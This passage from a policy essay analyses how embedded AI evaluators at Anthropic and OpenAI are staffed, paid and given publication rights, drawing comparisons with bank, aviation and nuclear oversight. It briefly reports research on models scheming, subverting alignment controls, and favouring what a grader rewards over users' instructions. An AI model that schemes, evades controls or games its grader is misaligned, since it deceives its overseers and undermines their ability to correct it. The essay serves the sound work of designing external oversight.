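After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, a committee of the US House of Representatives investigated how the FAA had approved the aircraft. Its 2020 report criticised FAA managers for overruling the agency's technical specialists in Boeing's favour. As at the New York Fed, people with detailed knowledge objected, but more senior staff rejected their objections.

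The committee also drew on survey evidence that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA felt undue pressure. A survey can detect pressure that never led to an open dispute. But it measures only perceived pressure, so it can't show whether that pressure changed any decisions, and it misses any influence the employees didn't notice.

The Boeing case therefore adds a third place where a finding can disappear, before it reaches the regulator's team:

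| Where the finding is lost | What the files would show | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Among the company's own staff, who supply the evidence | A test result that never reached the assessor | Access to raw records, and a protected way for staff to speak to the assessor |
| In the assessing team | Nothing, or a vague note | A new reader, rotation, or a back-check with its own tests |
| Among the assessing body's managers | A clear draft and a milder final version | Preserved drafts, written reasons for changes, and a route past the manager |

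A law Congress passed at the end of 2020 strengthened the FAA's control over company employees who act on its behalf and took steps against interference with their work. This mainly addresses the first row of the table and does less about FAA managers who side with Boeing against FAA engineers. A fall in reported pressure after the reform would be encouraging but hard to interpret, because Boeing, its employees and the FAA were all under intense scrutiny by then.

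Embedded AI evaluators have one advantage over Boeing's employees, which is that the developer doesn't employ them. But they still rely heavily on the developer's staff, who are in the same position as Boeing's employees. If a developer's safety researcher runs a test and her manager discourages her from passing on the result, even an honest evaluator may never hear of it. METR's proposal that developers allow private staff interviews, which Reuters reported in October 2026, would give such a researcher some protection.

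### Limits on time, and teams with several employers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can watch the ordinary daily work that a visiting inspector would miss. The commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, to keep her from becoming too close to its staff. It accepts that she will therefore have to leave when she knows the plant best.

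Limiting how long an inspector stays at one site addresses only one of the ways a finding gets lost. It may keep a resident inspector from identifying with the plant, but it doesn't help her if her superiors reject what she reports. Florida's restaurant inspections suggest that a limit of several years is also too long to keep her attention fresh. The best reason for a limit is to stop friendships and expectations from building up, which fits what the bribery experiments found about changing partners.

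The ECB tries to combine close knowledge of each bank with outside comparison. Since 2014, each of the euro area's largest banks has had its own joint supervisory team, with staff from the ECB and national supervisors. The ECB rotates staff between teams, and specialists outside the teams compare one bank with another. A team that has come to see its bank's practices as normal may learn from these comparisons that no other bank follows them.

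Drawing a team from different employers could matter as much as rotating its members. When everyone reports through the same chain of command, one nervous director can soften the whole team's work. On a joint team, a dissenter has colleagues whose careers don't depend on that director. State examiners rated American banks more leniently than federal examiners did, which is a reason to combine local and central staff. But those examiners took turns, whereas a joint team has to agree on a single view. It could adopt the stricter opinion or weaken it into the kind of consensus that Beim criticised.

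The nuclear commission and the ECB are evidence that experienced supervisors take familiarity seriously enough to adopt a remedy, but this doesn't show that the remedy works. Testing the time limit would require comparing what an inspector found in her last year at a plant with what her successor found there, and then checking which of them was right.

### Cases that became known because something failed

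Investigators examined the New York Fed and the FAA because of a financial crisis, a dismissed examiner and two air crashes. Choosing cases this way makes dedicated teams look bad. Suppose 100 companies have dedicated teams, 100 have pooled staff, and five in each group suffer a disaster. If the largest and riskiest companies usually have dedicated teams, the public will mostly hear about disasters under dedicated teams, even though both groups fail at the same rate.

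These reports leave out cases where a resident inspector noticed a problem, the company fixed it and nobody wrote about it. Such cases are especially hard to find in bank supervision, because so much of it is confidential. The reports also don't show how the same company would have fared under pooled staff. At Goldman, the resident examiner's managers overruled her finding that the firm lacked a policy, but a pooled examiner might have missed the problem altogether.

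Hindsight also distorts accounts of failures. After a crash, investigators search for warnings and find them, but they don't search as hard for similar warnings that managers dismissed correctly. Suppose an agency's specialists raise 50 objections a year, their managers reject 20, and one of those rejections later proves deadly. Investigators will describe that one, but they can't tell whether the managers were too ready to reject objections unless they also look at the other 19.

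These cases show that an organisation can place capable, sceptical people inside a company and still fail to pass their findings up to its own senior staff, but they can't establish that dedicated teams cause leniency.

### Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners

According to Clubic, Anthropic uses bank supervision to explain why it has let METR's evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic argues that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners there to catch dangerous risk-taking in time. It admits that the parallel is imperfect.

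The comparison with bank examiners makes a sound case for giving evaluators access, but METR lacks the examiners' authority. A bank has to admit its examiners, while Anthropic has admitted METR by choice. METR also can't make Anthropic fix a problem, whereas examiners can direct a bank to do so, and a bank that ignores them can face formal enforcement and fines.

Evaluators' access may also be narrower. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies aren't giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. The blog post *Experts Everywhere* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) quotes two Wharton business school professors who point out that banks share information with supervisors that they could never safely disclose to the public. The professors want a similar government supervisor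 for frontier AI. Such sharing is easier when confidentiality is backed by law than when it rests on a contract between two private organisations.

METR is better off than a bank examiner in that it can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, apart from narrowly defined redactions. The public learned about the dispute over Goldman only because Segarra sued and journalists released her secret recordings more than two years after her dismissal. The right to publish gives an evaluator some leverage of her own, if her managers at METR let her use it.

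Jacob Krell, a director at the cybersecurity firm Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined process. The six people have an employee's access, which also gives them as many documents to read as an employee has. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up while important things go unreviewed. He still prefers the arrangement to having none, and regards it as a pilot.

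Krell works in an industry that sells security services, but his argument holds up. The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) illustrates the difference in scale. The New York Fed's Bank Supervision Group was adding the equivalent of 96.5 staff, an increase of 18.2%, which implies a total of roughly 630 after the increase. Those people covered every bank the New York Fed supervised, so the total shows how many colleagues an examiner could turn to, not how many examiners each bank had.

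If a team of six finds a serious flaw, the flaw is real despite the team's size, but a reassuring report from the same team covers only what it had time to examine. A small team should therefore list what it examined and what it left out, so that readers don't assume it approved of a training run that its report doesn't mention.

Team size also affects independence. If a team has only six people, the developer can easily guess who wrote a critical passage. If one member leaves to join the developer, the team loses a sixth of its people and perhaps the only one who understood a certain system. A team this small may also have nobody free to repeat a colleague's work.

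A resident team needs support from outside the company as well as enough people inside it. A nuclear plant has only a few resident inspectors, but they can do useful work because the commission has specialists elsewhere who can visit, check a calculation or compare the plant with others. The information wall around METR's team at Anthropic protects the company's secrets, but it also keeps METR's other researchers from seeing the team's work, so the six lack this kind of support. Letting one or two senior reviewers through the wall, under the same confidentiality terms, might improve the findings more than adding several people to the team.

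Adding staff also creates problems. The Fed's 2009 memorandum called the inflow of new people unprecedented and warned that it raised operational risk. Newcomers from the industry brought valuable experience but could take time to develop a supervisor's perspective, and several key officers and managers had no background in supervision. An AI evaluator that grew from six people to 60 in a year would probably hire many of them from developers for their experience.

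### When leaders take away the examiners' tools

Recent changes at the Fed show that leaders can weaken an examining team without changing any individual finding. For years, examiners' main tool was the "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a confidential instruction to a bank to fix a problem. If the bank didn't fix it, the Fed could escalate to formal enforcement.

In October 2025 the Fed said it would keep MRAs for material financial risks and flag other problems through non-binding "observations". It had scrapped observations in 2013 after the financial crisis showed that banks mostly ignored them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Wall Street banks push Fed to lock in supervisory overhaul before 2028* (2026). Banks are now asking for written assurances that supervisors won't turn an observation into an MRA unless the facts change. If the Fed agrees, an examiner could not escalate an observation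 just because a bank had ignored it for a year.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed official in charge of the changes, says supervisors have been bogged down in small missteps and she wants them to concentrate on real risks. She has a point, because supervisors can issue many findings and still miss the main danger. Silicon Valley Bank had 19 open MRAs when it collapsed in 2023, and most of them didn't concern the problems that brought it down.

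By contrast, Michael Barr, another Fed governor, warned in *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (2025) that efforts to scale back examiner coverage and dilute ratings would make it harder for examiners to act in time. He cites research finding that more closely supervised banks have steadier income and fewer loan losses, and are just as profitable. That research supports having more supervision, but it doesn't show whether dedicated teams supervise better than pooled ones.

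Whichever of them is right about banks, staffing the team differently would not have affected the outcome. Examiners lose MRAs at the same time whether they rotate between banks or have spent ten years at one. Embedded AI evaluators start in roughly the position that the Fed's examiners are moving towards, since everything they tell a developer is an observation in this sense. They rely on publication instead of enforcement, so a change in publication rights would matter as much to them as the loss of MRAs does to bank examiners.

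The Wharton professors' proposal would let the president appoint the AI supervisor's leaders with the Senate's consent and remove them, but would insulate the expert staff from day-to-day political pressure. Insulated staff can write honest findings, but the leaders would still decide which findings count and what a developer must do about them. The blogger who quotes the professors rejects their plan partly because Silvergate, Signature and First Republic failed even though they had supervisors. Those failures are good evidence that supervision can miss obvious risks, though they don't show how many banks would have failed without it.

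### Leicht's case for permanent embedded oversight

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes the fullest argument for placing outsiders inside AI companies permanently. He wants the US government to secure access for third-party evaluators, who would investigate incidents and maintain a constant presence. A few of them would spend time in the company's Slack channels and cafeteria, look through logs and ask to speak to executives. He thinks they should oversee the company as a whole because many of the worst risks come from its decisions, such as how to set up a training run, long before it has a finished model to test.

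Leicht prefers private evaluators to civil servants for several reasons. The government lacks the necessary expertise. Departments are competing for control of AI policy, and an outside organisation can serve whichever wins. Evaluators already have a rapport with developers' safety teams, and he expects a Slack channel would go quiet if security agency officials joined it. He also considers it too intrusive to place government officials inside private companies, and wants a layer of separation between the government and the companies.

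Leicht concedes that rapport can lead to capture. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics already say that METR isn't really independent of Anthropic, because METR grew out of the AI safety movement, to which Anthropic has ties. Leicht argues that capture is a much bigger problem while evaluations are voluntary, and that evaluators can be more adversarial once the government requires evaluations.

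A legal mandate would remove developers' threat to end access, and with it the pressure on an evaluating organisation's survival. The New York Fed's experience suggests that this won't be enough. Its examiners had a mandate all along, and Beim still found them deferential and afraid of their bosses. Leicht acknowledges that a social risk of capture would remain even with better incentives. He suggests rotating evaluators and having more evaluating organisations, and concludes that the government would have to oversee the evaluators, which he calls an open problem.

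Under Leicht's plan, developers would also gain more by pressuring government officials than by pressuring evaluators. He doubts that Congress will act in time, so he would begin with informal requests from the White House, which developers would grant for fear of something worse. Evaluators would have little practical authority beyond what the government asks of them. If they saw a company take an unacceptable risk, they would call an official who could intervene.

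A developer that wanted to suppress a finding would then have little reason to cultivate the six people in its office, because it could go to the official instead and argue that the evaluators were exaggerating or that a delay would help a foreign rival. Leicht acknowledges that his proposal leaves much of AI governance to the executive and that people who distrust the administration will be uneasy with it. He thinks the trade-off is worthwhile because no legislation is in sight.

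Two changes would make Leicht's plan less dependent on one official. The evaluators could keep the right to publish when the government does nothing, so that a rejected warning could still become public. The permanent team could also draw its members from at least two organisations, each filing its own findings, as long as neither the developer nor the official could pick individual members. Leicht already argues that relying on METR alone is unreasonable. He currently considers METR the closest to a complete embedded evaluator, with Apollo Research approaching that level and others able to do only parts of the job, so a joint team would have to start with the work that two organisations can both do.

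## What the contracts and policies of AI evaluators provide

Unlike bank examiners, embedded AI evaluators get most of their powers from a contract with the developer, which usually has more bargaining power. These contracts are mostly private, so the public learns about them from announcements and journalists. Anthropic announced its terms in October 2026, and OpenAI followed in November.

Many of the clauses set rules about people, such as who may join a team and which employees it may question. A few protect the evaluator's judgement, but more protect the developer's secrets. Some of the clauses that protect secrets also make the evaluator easier to influence.

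### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic wants to account publicly for its safety decisions, but says it can't publish all the information behind them because some would help malicious actors or competitors. Its solution, described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to give outsiders deep access and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and Infobae reports that it also says they need sufficient access and freedom to publish observations without prior restrictions.

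Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier, such as SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The third tier, which only METR has reached, adds employee-like access but has similar publication rights, according to Reuters. Moving from the first tier to the second therefore matters more for an evaluator's independence than moving from the second to the third.

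Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. New evaluators may well misread an unfamiliar system, but a right to comment would let Anthropic correct them, and a right to redact would protect its secrets. The additional right to approve a report matters only when Anthropic still disputes a conclusion after commenting, which is when an evaluator most needs to be able to publish.

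METR's six embedded staff have roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

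Anthropic has therefore reduced the risk of leaks partly by withholding a secret from METR, which restricts METR less than a ban on working for rivals would. But METR may still miss something important, such as a new architecture that lets a model do more of its reasoning in a form that nobody can read.

The information wall hides the embedded team's work even from METR researchers on other Anthropic projects. One of these projects produced a report in November on how fast Anthropic's development was accelerating. For that report, METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work was separate from the embedded arrangement.

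This wall mainly protects Anthropic's secrets by limiting how many people know them. It could also help METR's judgement if the two groups examined the same question and filed their findings separately, like the two regulators in Laffont and Martimort's model. But neither group knows what Anthropic has told the other, so if Anthropic's employees gave them inconsistent accounts, METR might not notice until both groups had published.

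### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic chose a paid evaluator before it announced METR's embedded team. On 18 September 2026, it announced a partnership with Accenture. Faculty will lead the work of attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

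Anthropic acknowledges the problem with paying its own evaluator and thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic says no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists yet. But the developers have enough money to create one. Anthropic's $1 billion, spread evenly over five years, would come to $200 million a year, several times what Koivula and Tlaie would ask a leading developer to contribute to a common fund.

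Accenture may also have other business with Anthropic at stake. *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator* (claudenews, 2026) describes Accenture as a customer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and as a partner in deploying Anthropic's products. This comes from a commentator, not a published contract, but Anthropic itself presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as a reason to choose it.

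That knowledge could improve the evaluation, but some findings could cost Accenture money. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe to leave unattended in a company's computer systems, the finding could endanger Faculty's contract with Anthropic and disrupt projects for Accenture clients who had already installed Claude. Accenture's managers would have a reason to want a milder report even if Anthropic never complained.

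As on Wall Street, a wall between Faculty and the staff who deploy AI for Accenture's clients could stop one group from lobbying the other, but the same senior managers would still benefit from both businesses.

Accenture has an advantage over a small nonprofit in that it serves businesses and governments in many industries and could probably survive losing Anthropic's fees. claudenews also argues that a large consultancy can supply people and processes that a small nonprofit can't. Faculty, Accenture's subsidiary, is more exposed to the loss of Anthropic's fees, especially if evaluating Anthropic becomes a large part of its work. Accenture could reduce this exposure by guaranteeing the evaluators' jobs and budget for several years, whatever they report.

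METR takes no payment for its assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided it with access and tokens, the units in which developers measure the use of their models. Boston 25 News reports that METR, which is funded by donations, uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer stopped providing them, some of METR's other work would become more expensive.

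Transluce's agreement with OpenAI involves fewer benefits of this kind. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot. OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and a temporary on-site workspace. These resources help Transluce do the assessment but, unlike general-purpose tokens, do little to support the rest of the organisation.

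METR has also done work that doesn't need a developer's consent. Its list of assessments includes at least twelve partnerships with developers and three assessments with no company involvement, which covered DeepSeek and Qwen models in the first half of 2025. Similar projects could provide work for staff whose access a developer had ended. These projects would need funding from donors, because no developer would have a reason to supply free tokens.

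### OpenAI's four agreements

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's four agreements together with protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, employee discussions, disputes and publication. The four organisations have different tasks:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models subvert their own alignment or the controls on them.
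- METR will carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring. Both will focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour.
- Transluce will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour.

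Critics object most strongly to the limited access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

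Sam Altman had promised employee-like access in September, so this criticism rests on a standard that OpenAI had accepted. Mowshowitz also gives OpenAI credit for choosing credible organisations when nobody was forcing it to act. OpenAI links the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly meet the accord's commitments.

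OpenAI's Lama Ahmad defended the arrangement, saying assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, according to Boise State Public Radio.

Starting with narrow questions is reasonable for six people with four months, because a team that asked for everything could spend most of that time working out what it had received. But OpenAI also decides what counts as necessary. An outsider can't easily ask for a record she doesn't know exists, and a narrow scope makes her less likely to come across it.

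Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI gives each evaluator different terms, including very different amounts of time and access. Some variation makes sense because Transluce needs evaluation records and Goodfire needs access to the model's internals. Different rights to publish or speak to staff are harder to justify. A developer that negotiates these rights separately with each evaluator can offer the weakest terms to whichever one most needs the work. If all four evaluators insisted on the same basic rights, OpenAI would find it harder to play them off against one another.

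Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. That gives OpenAI a reason to avoid unreasonable refusals, but it works only if Transluce is willing to criticise the company while the two are still negotiating. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will report on the first assessment while it may want better terms for the next. SecureBio is in a similar position at Anthropic.

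Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential Apollo's right, under its agreement with OpenAI, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can still withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. If Apollo explains which conclusions are less certain as a result, readers can at least avoid mistaking missing evidence for evidence of safety.

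### Evaluators who have already helped the developer

Under Goodfire's agreement, its researchers will help correct undesired behaviour and improve alignment, and will also publish what they discover. A functional split would separate these two jobs. The researchers may judge models that they helped to repair, and Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest that this could bias even researchers who try hard to be accurate. OpenAI could avoid the problem by treating Goodfire as a technical adviser and asking someone else to check whether the repairs worked.

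Apollo's position is less clear-cut. It has worked with OpenAI on tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer doesn't share. It will now judge whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion. Apollo's researchers may be inclined to trust a method they helped test, but they have less reason to defend it after testing it for weaknesses than they would if they had designed it.

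The earlier collaboration also produced findings that were uncomfortable for OpenAI. According to Apollo Research, it showed that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. Working with a developer therefore needn't prevent an evaluator from publishing bad news, though this doesn't prove that Apollo was free from influence.

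Apollo could assign the new assessment to people who hadn't taken part in the earlier work. They would initially know less about OpenAI's methods and might need to ask the original researchers questions, but someone without a stake in the earlier conclusions could still write the verdict.

### What employees may tell an evaluator

METR's embedded team can talk to Anthropic's employees almost as colleagues would, but Apollo may freely question only people OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all.

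According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. If the researcher can see the system's logs, she can confirm this and publish it. If she can't, she needs OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but the public won't learn what the engineer said.

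Requiring confirmation is reasonable because the engineer may have misunderstood, or may be describing a test system that never monitored a real model. Employees would also be reluctant to speak to an evaluator who published every remark. But OpenAI provides the confirmation and has something to lose by giving it. A rule that required either accounts from two independent employees or one written record would guard against mistakes without letting the developer decide whether to confirm the remark.

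Asking for attestation may also reveal the source. If OpenAI has approved only a few people to discuss monitoring, its managers may guess who mentioned the missing week. Employees who anticipate this may say only what they would say in front of their managers. Private interviews would protect them better, but only if Apollo could investigate a claim without immediately telling OpenAI who made it.

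Assessors can ask OpenAI to add people to the approved list, and the company says it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. This eases the restrictions, but how much depends on how often and how quickly OpenAI agrees. A two-week wait would use up a third of a six-week assessment.

### Redactions and disputes

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks the company's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This right makes it riskier for Anthropic to hide an embarrassing fact by calling it a trade secret.

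OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has a broader definition of what OpenAI may ask to hide. It covers intellectual property and "other non-public information", which includes almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo's terms are better on one point, since OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports a conclusion.

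These rights leave readers unable to check a finding when the evidence for it is redacted. Suppose Transluce concludes that an OpenAI evaluation misses half the cases of deception, but has to redact the examples that show this. Readers would have to trust Transluce's judgement, and OpenAI could dispute the figure without having to explain the examples. A second evaluator with access to the full evidence could resolve the dispute better than another statement from either side.

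Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If that model deceived its users but the released models didn't, Transluce's public report could cover only the more reassuring results. Transluce has disclosed the restriction, so readers are warned not to apply its conclusions to internal models. Apollo, by contrast, plans to publish a report that covers internal deployment. If ordinary redactions are enough to protect OpenAI's secrets in that report, it is hard to see why Transluce's results need a complete ban.

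OpenAI's own governing bodies handle disputes with Transluce. Transluce first raises them with its contact at the company, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

The New York Fed's experience suggests that this route past the executives is valuable. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance. It may be independent enough to hear a warning that executives would rather ignore, yet still share their wish to protect the company's reputation. Under the terms Transluce describes, neither side can take a disputed redaction to an outside arbitrator.

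### The conditions that evaluators want

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) provides a standard for judging the companies' terms. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed this open letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want developers to work with several evaluating organisations and to encourage those organisations to share where their conclusions differ. They also want evaluators to have access like that of highly privileged employees and to be able to speak privately with relevant staff.

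Under the letter's conditions, a developer shouldn't own or govern its evaluator or have other significant business with it. If claudenews describes Accenture's relationship with Anthropic correctly, Accenture would probably fail this test. Developers may pay evaluators under these conditions, but no payment or reward may depend on the findings, and funding should continue even if the findings are unflattering.

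A fixed fee could meet the first part of this condition and still leave the evaluator under pressure to write a mild report if the developer will soon decide whether to renew the contract. The requirement for continued funding addresses this problem, but only a commitment that the developer can't easily cancel would meet that requirement.

The letter's signatories include people from METR and SecureBio, and the chief executive of Transluce, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. They have an interest in better access and secure funding, so a developer may reasonably question whether an evaluator needs everything they demand. The conditions are still useful because people who do this work know which restrictions would prevent them from reaching a conclusion.

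Evaluators have also accepted much less than the letter asks for. Transluce's chief executive signed it in September, and in November Transluce announced that it would have less access to OpenAI than an employee has. Starting with a limited pilot may be better than having no access, but it also shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has when a developer can decline to offer more.

The forum also has a more formal standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its pilot. Reporting against a common standard would make it easier to compare evaluators' conditions across developers, but it wouldn't oblige developers to improve them.

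The table compares the best-known arrangements with the forum's letter. A dash marks a point that none of the terms described above covers.

| Arrangement | Staffing by developer | Payment | Team approval | Publication | Work for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people behind a wall within METR | No fee; free access and tokens | — | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise | METR also works at OpenAI |
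| Faculty at Anthropic | — | Anthropic pays | — | Anthropic was still working out the details in September | — |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | — | — | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI has a protocol on cooling-off periods |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Embedded staff for six weeks | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI approves each person | Editorial control, but broad redactions and no results on internal-only models | OpenAI has a protocol on cooling-off periods |
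| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Several organisations at each developer | No reward that depends on findings; funding continues after unflattering ones | No condition | Editorial control; time-limited redactions on specified grounds | No condition |

The letter sets no condition on team approval, which is a serious gap. A developer could still reject an evaluator's most sceptical researchers, even if the evaluator had full editorial control, secure funding and excellent access.

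### What the staffing clauses protect

A clause written to protect secrets can also affect an evaluator's judgement, sometimes for the worse. The clauses that Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluators have adopted or discussed fall roughly as follows:

| Staffing clause | Where it comes from | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Information wall around the embedded team | Anthropic and METR | The developer's secrets |
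| Approved list of employees whom evaluators may question | OpenAI and Apollo | The developer's secrets |
| Ban on working inside two developers at once | Under discussion in October 2026 | The developer's secrets |
| Developer's employees observe the evaluators at work | Under discussion in October 2026 | The developer's secrets |
| Developer approves each team member | OpenAI and Transluce | Both, if the developer uses it only for the stated reasons |
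| Cooling-off period | OpenAI's protocols | Either or both, depending on which jobs it covers |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | OpenAI's protocols | The evaluator's judgement |
| No equity in the assessed company | Anthropic's requirements | The evaluator's judgement |
| Removal of anyone with a financial interest from an evaluation | Apollo's general policy | The evaluator's judgement |

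OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It may have good reason to reject people who own shares in a rival or have leaked documents before, whatever their opinions. But confidentiality is such a broad ground that OpenAI could also use it to reject a researcher who has criticised the company in public. Transluce could discourage this by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and the general reason for each, without naming them. An outside body could also do the security screening and tell OpenAI only whether each person passed.

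Cooling-off periods can serve two different purposes. Banning evaluators from joining OpenAI soon after assessing it would protect their judgement by making a job offer less tempting, while banning them from joining its rivals would protect OpenAI's secrets. A ban that covered only rivals would make OpenAI's goodwill more valuable to evaluators. A fair clause would cover both moves for the same length of time.

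The proposed ban on working inside two developers at once would make evaluators more dependent on one company. It would also force small organisations to divide their few specialists. METR, which now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would need separate people for each.

Having a developer's employees observe the evaluators would probably do more harm. An observer could learn which weaknesses the evaluators were investigating before they had collected the evidence, and the company could start preparing its response. Evaluators often need to discuss a suspicion to find out whether it is true, but with an observer present they might wait until they were sure of it. Software that records which files the evaluators open would protect secrets with less interference, especially if an outside security firm kept the records and showed the developer only signs of a leak.

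Rules about equity and other financial interests are easier to justify because they do little harm to the evaluation. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluations of it. Such rules will matter more if Anthropic completes the share sale it was preparing in November, because individual evaluators could then buy its shares on the open market. The rules don't cover someone who hopes to work for the company or has close friends there, so evaluators also have to disclose interests that aren't financial.

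Secrecy clauses can also hinder staffing arrangements that would protect judgement. Transluce would need OpenAI's approval to rotate a new person into its OpenAI team. A METR colleague rechecking the embedded team's work at Anthropic would need access to material behind the information wall. Apollo's general policy of giving sensitive information to as few people as practical makes it harder to find a second reviewer who knows enough.

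Evaluators could solve part of this problem by asking the developer, before an assessment starts, to approve a reserve group of staff along with the main team. They could then choose replacements and reviewers from the reserve without further permission. The reserve would need to be large enough that the developer couldn't predict who would review a particular finding. Keeping these people available would cost money, and a small organisation might not have enough of them to cover two developers.

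## What reported disputes show about pressure on AI evaluators

Developers and evaluators negotiate in private, and only a few of their disagreements have become public. The best-documented ones date from the second half of 2026 and concern who would control publication, why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and how METR and Redwood Research edited their report on the Hugging Face attack. Most of the evidence comes from the parties themselves or from anonymous sources.

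### The October negotiations over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

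The companies disputed only part of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. But it confirmed that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. That could be true even if OpenAI wanted broad powers to redact, which it later obtained from Transluce. Reuters also saw a contract showing that developers can already bar some evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

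Reuters' sources may have been taking part in the talks and may have hoped that publicity would help their side. Without seeing a draft contract, outsiders can't tell whether "strict editorial control" meant a veto over conclusions or a long list of secrets. The evidence for the proposed ban on working inside two developers at once is even weaker. It comes from one unnamed person, who described the ban as a way to prevent leaks, and the terms made public in November don't show whether anyone adopted it.

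Evaluators could hardly have changed these negotiations by reorganising their staff, because a contract that gives a developer the right to approve reports binds the whole organisation. Having one group negotiate access and another write the report could at least keep the writers from having to ask the company for favours. A second reviewer could record what the developer removed, but the same contract would limit what she could publish.

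METR obtained better terms when it dealt with several developers together. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had involved. Buck Shlegeris notes that METR deliberately made it very hard to compare the companies in this report. Each company therefore had less to lose from a bad finding, a condition Laffont and Tirole recommend as a defence against capture. This may be why the companies agreed to better terms, although METR doesn't say so. However, readers can't easily tell which developer has a problem.

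### The three dismissals at OpenAI

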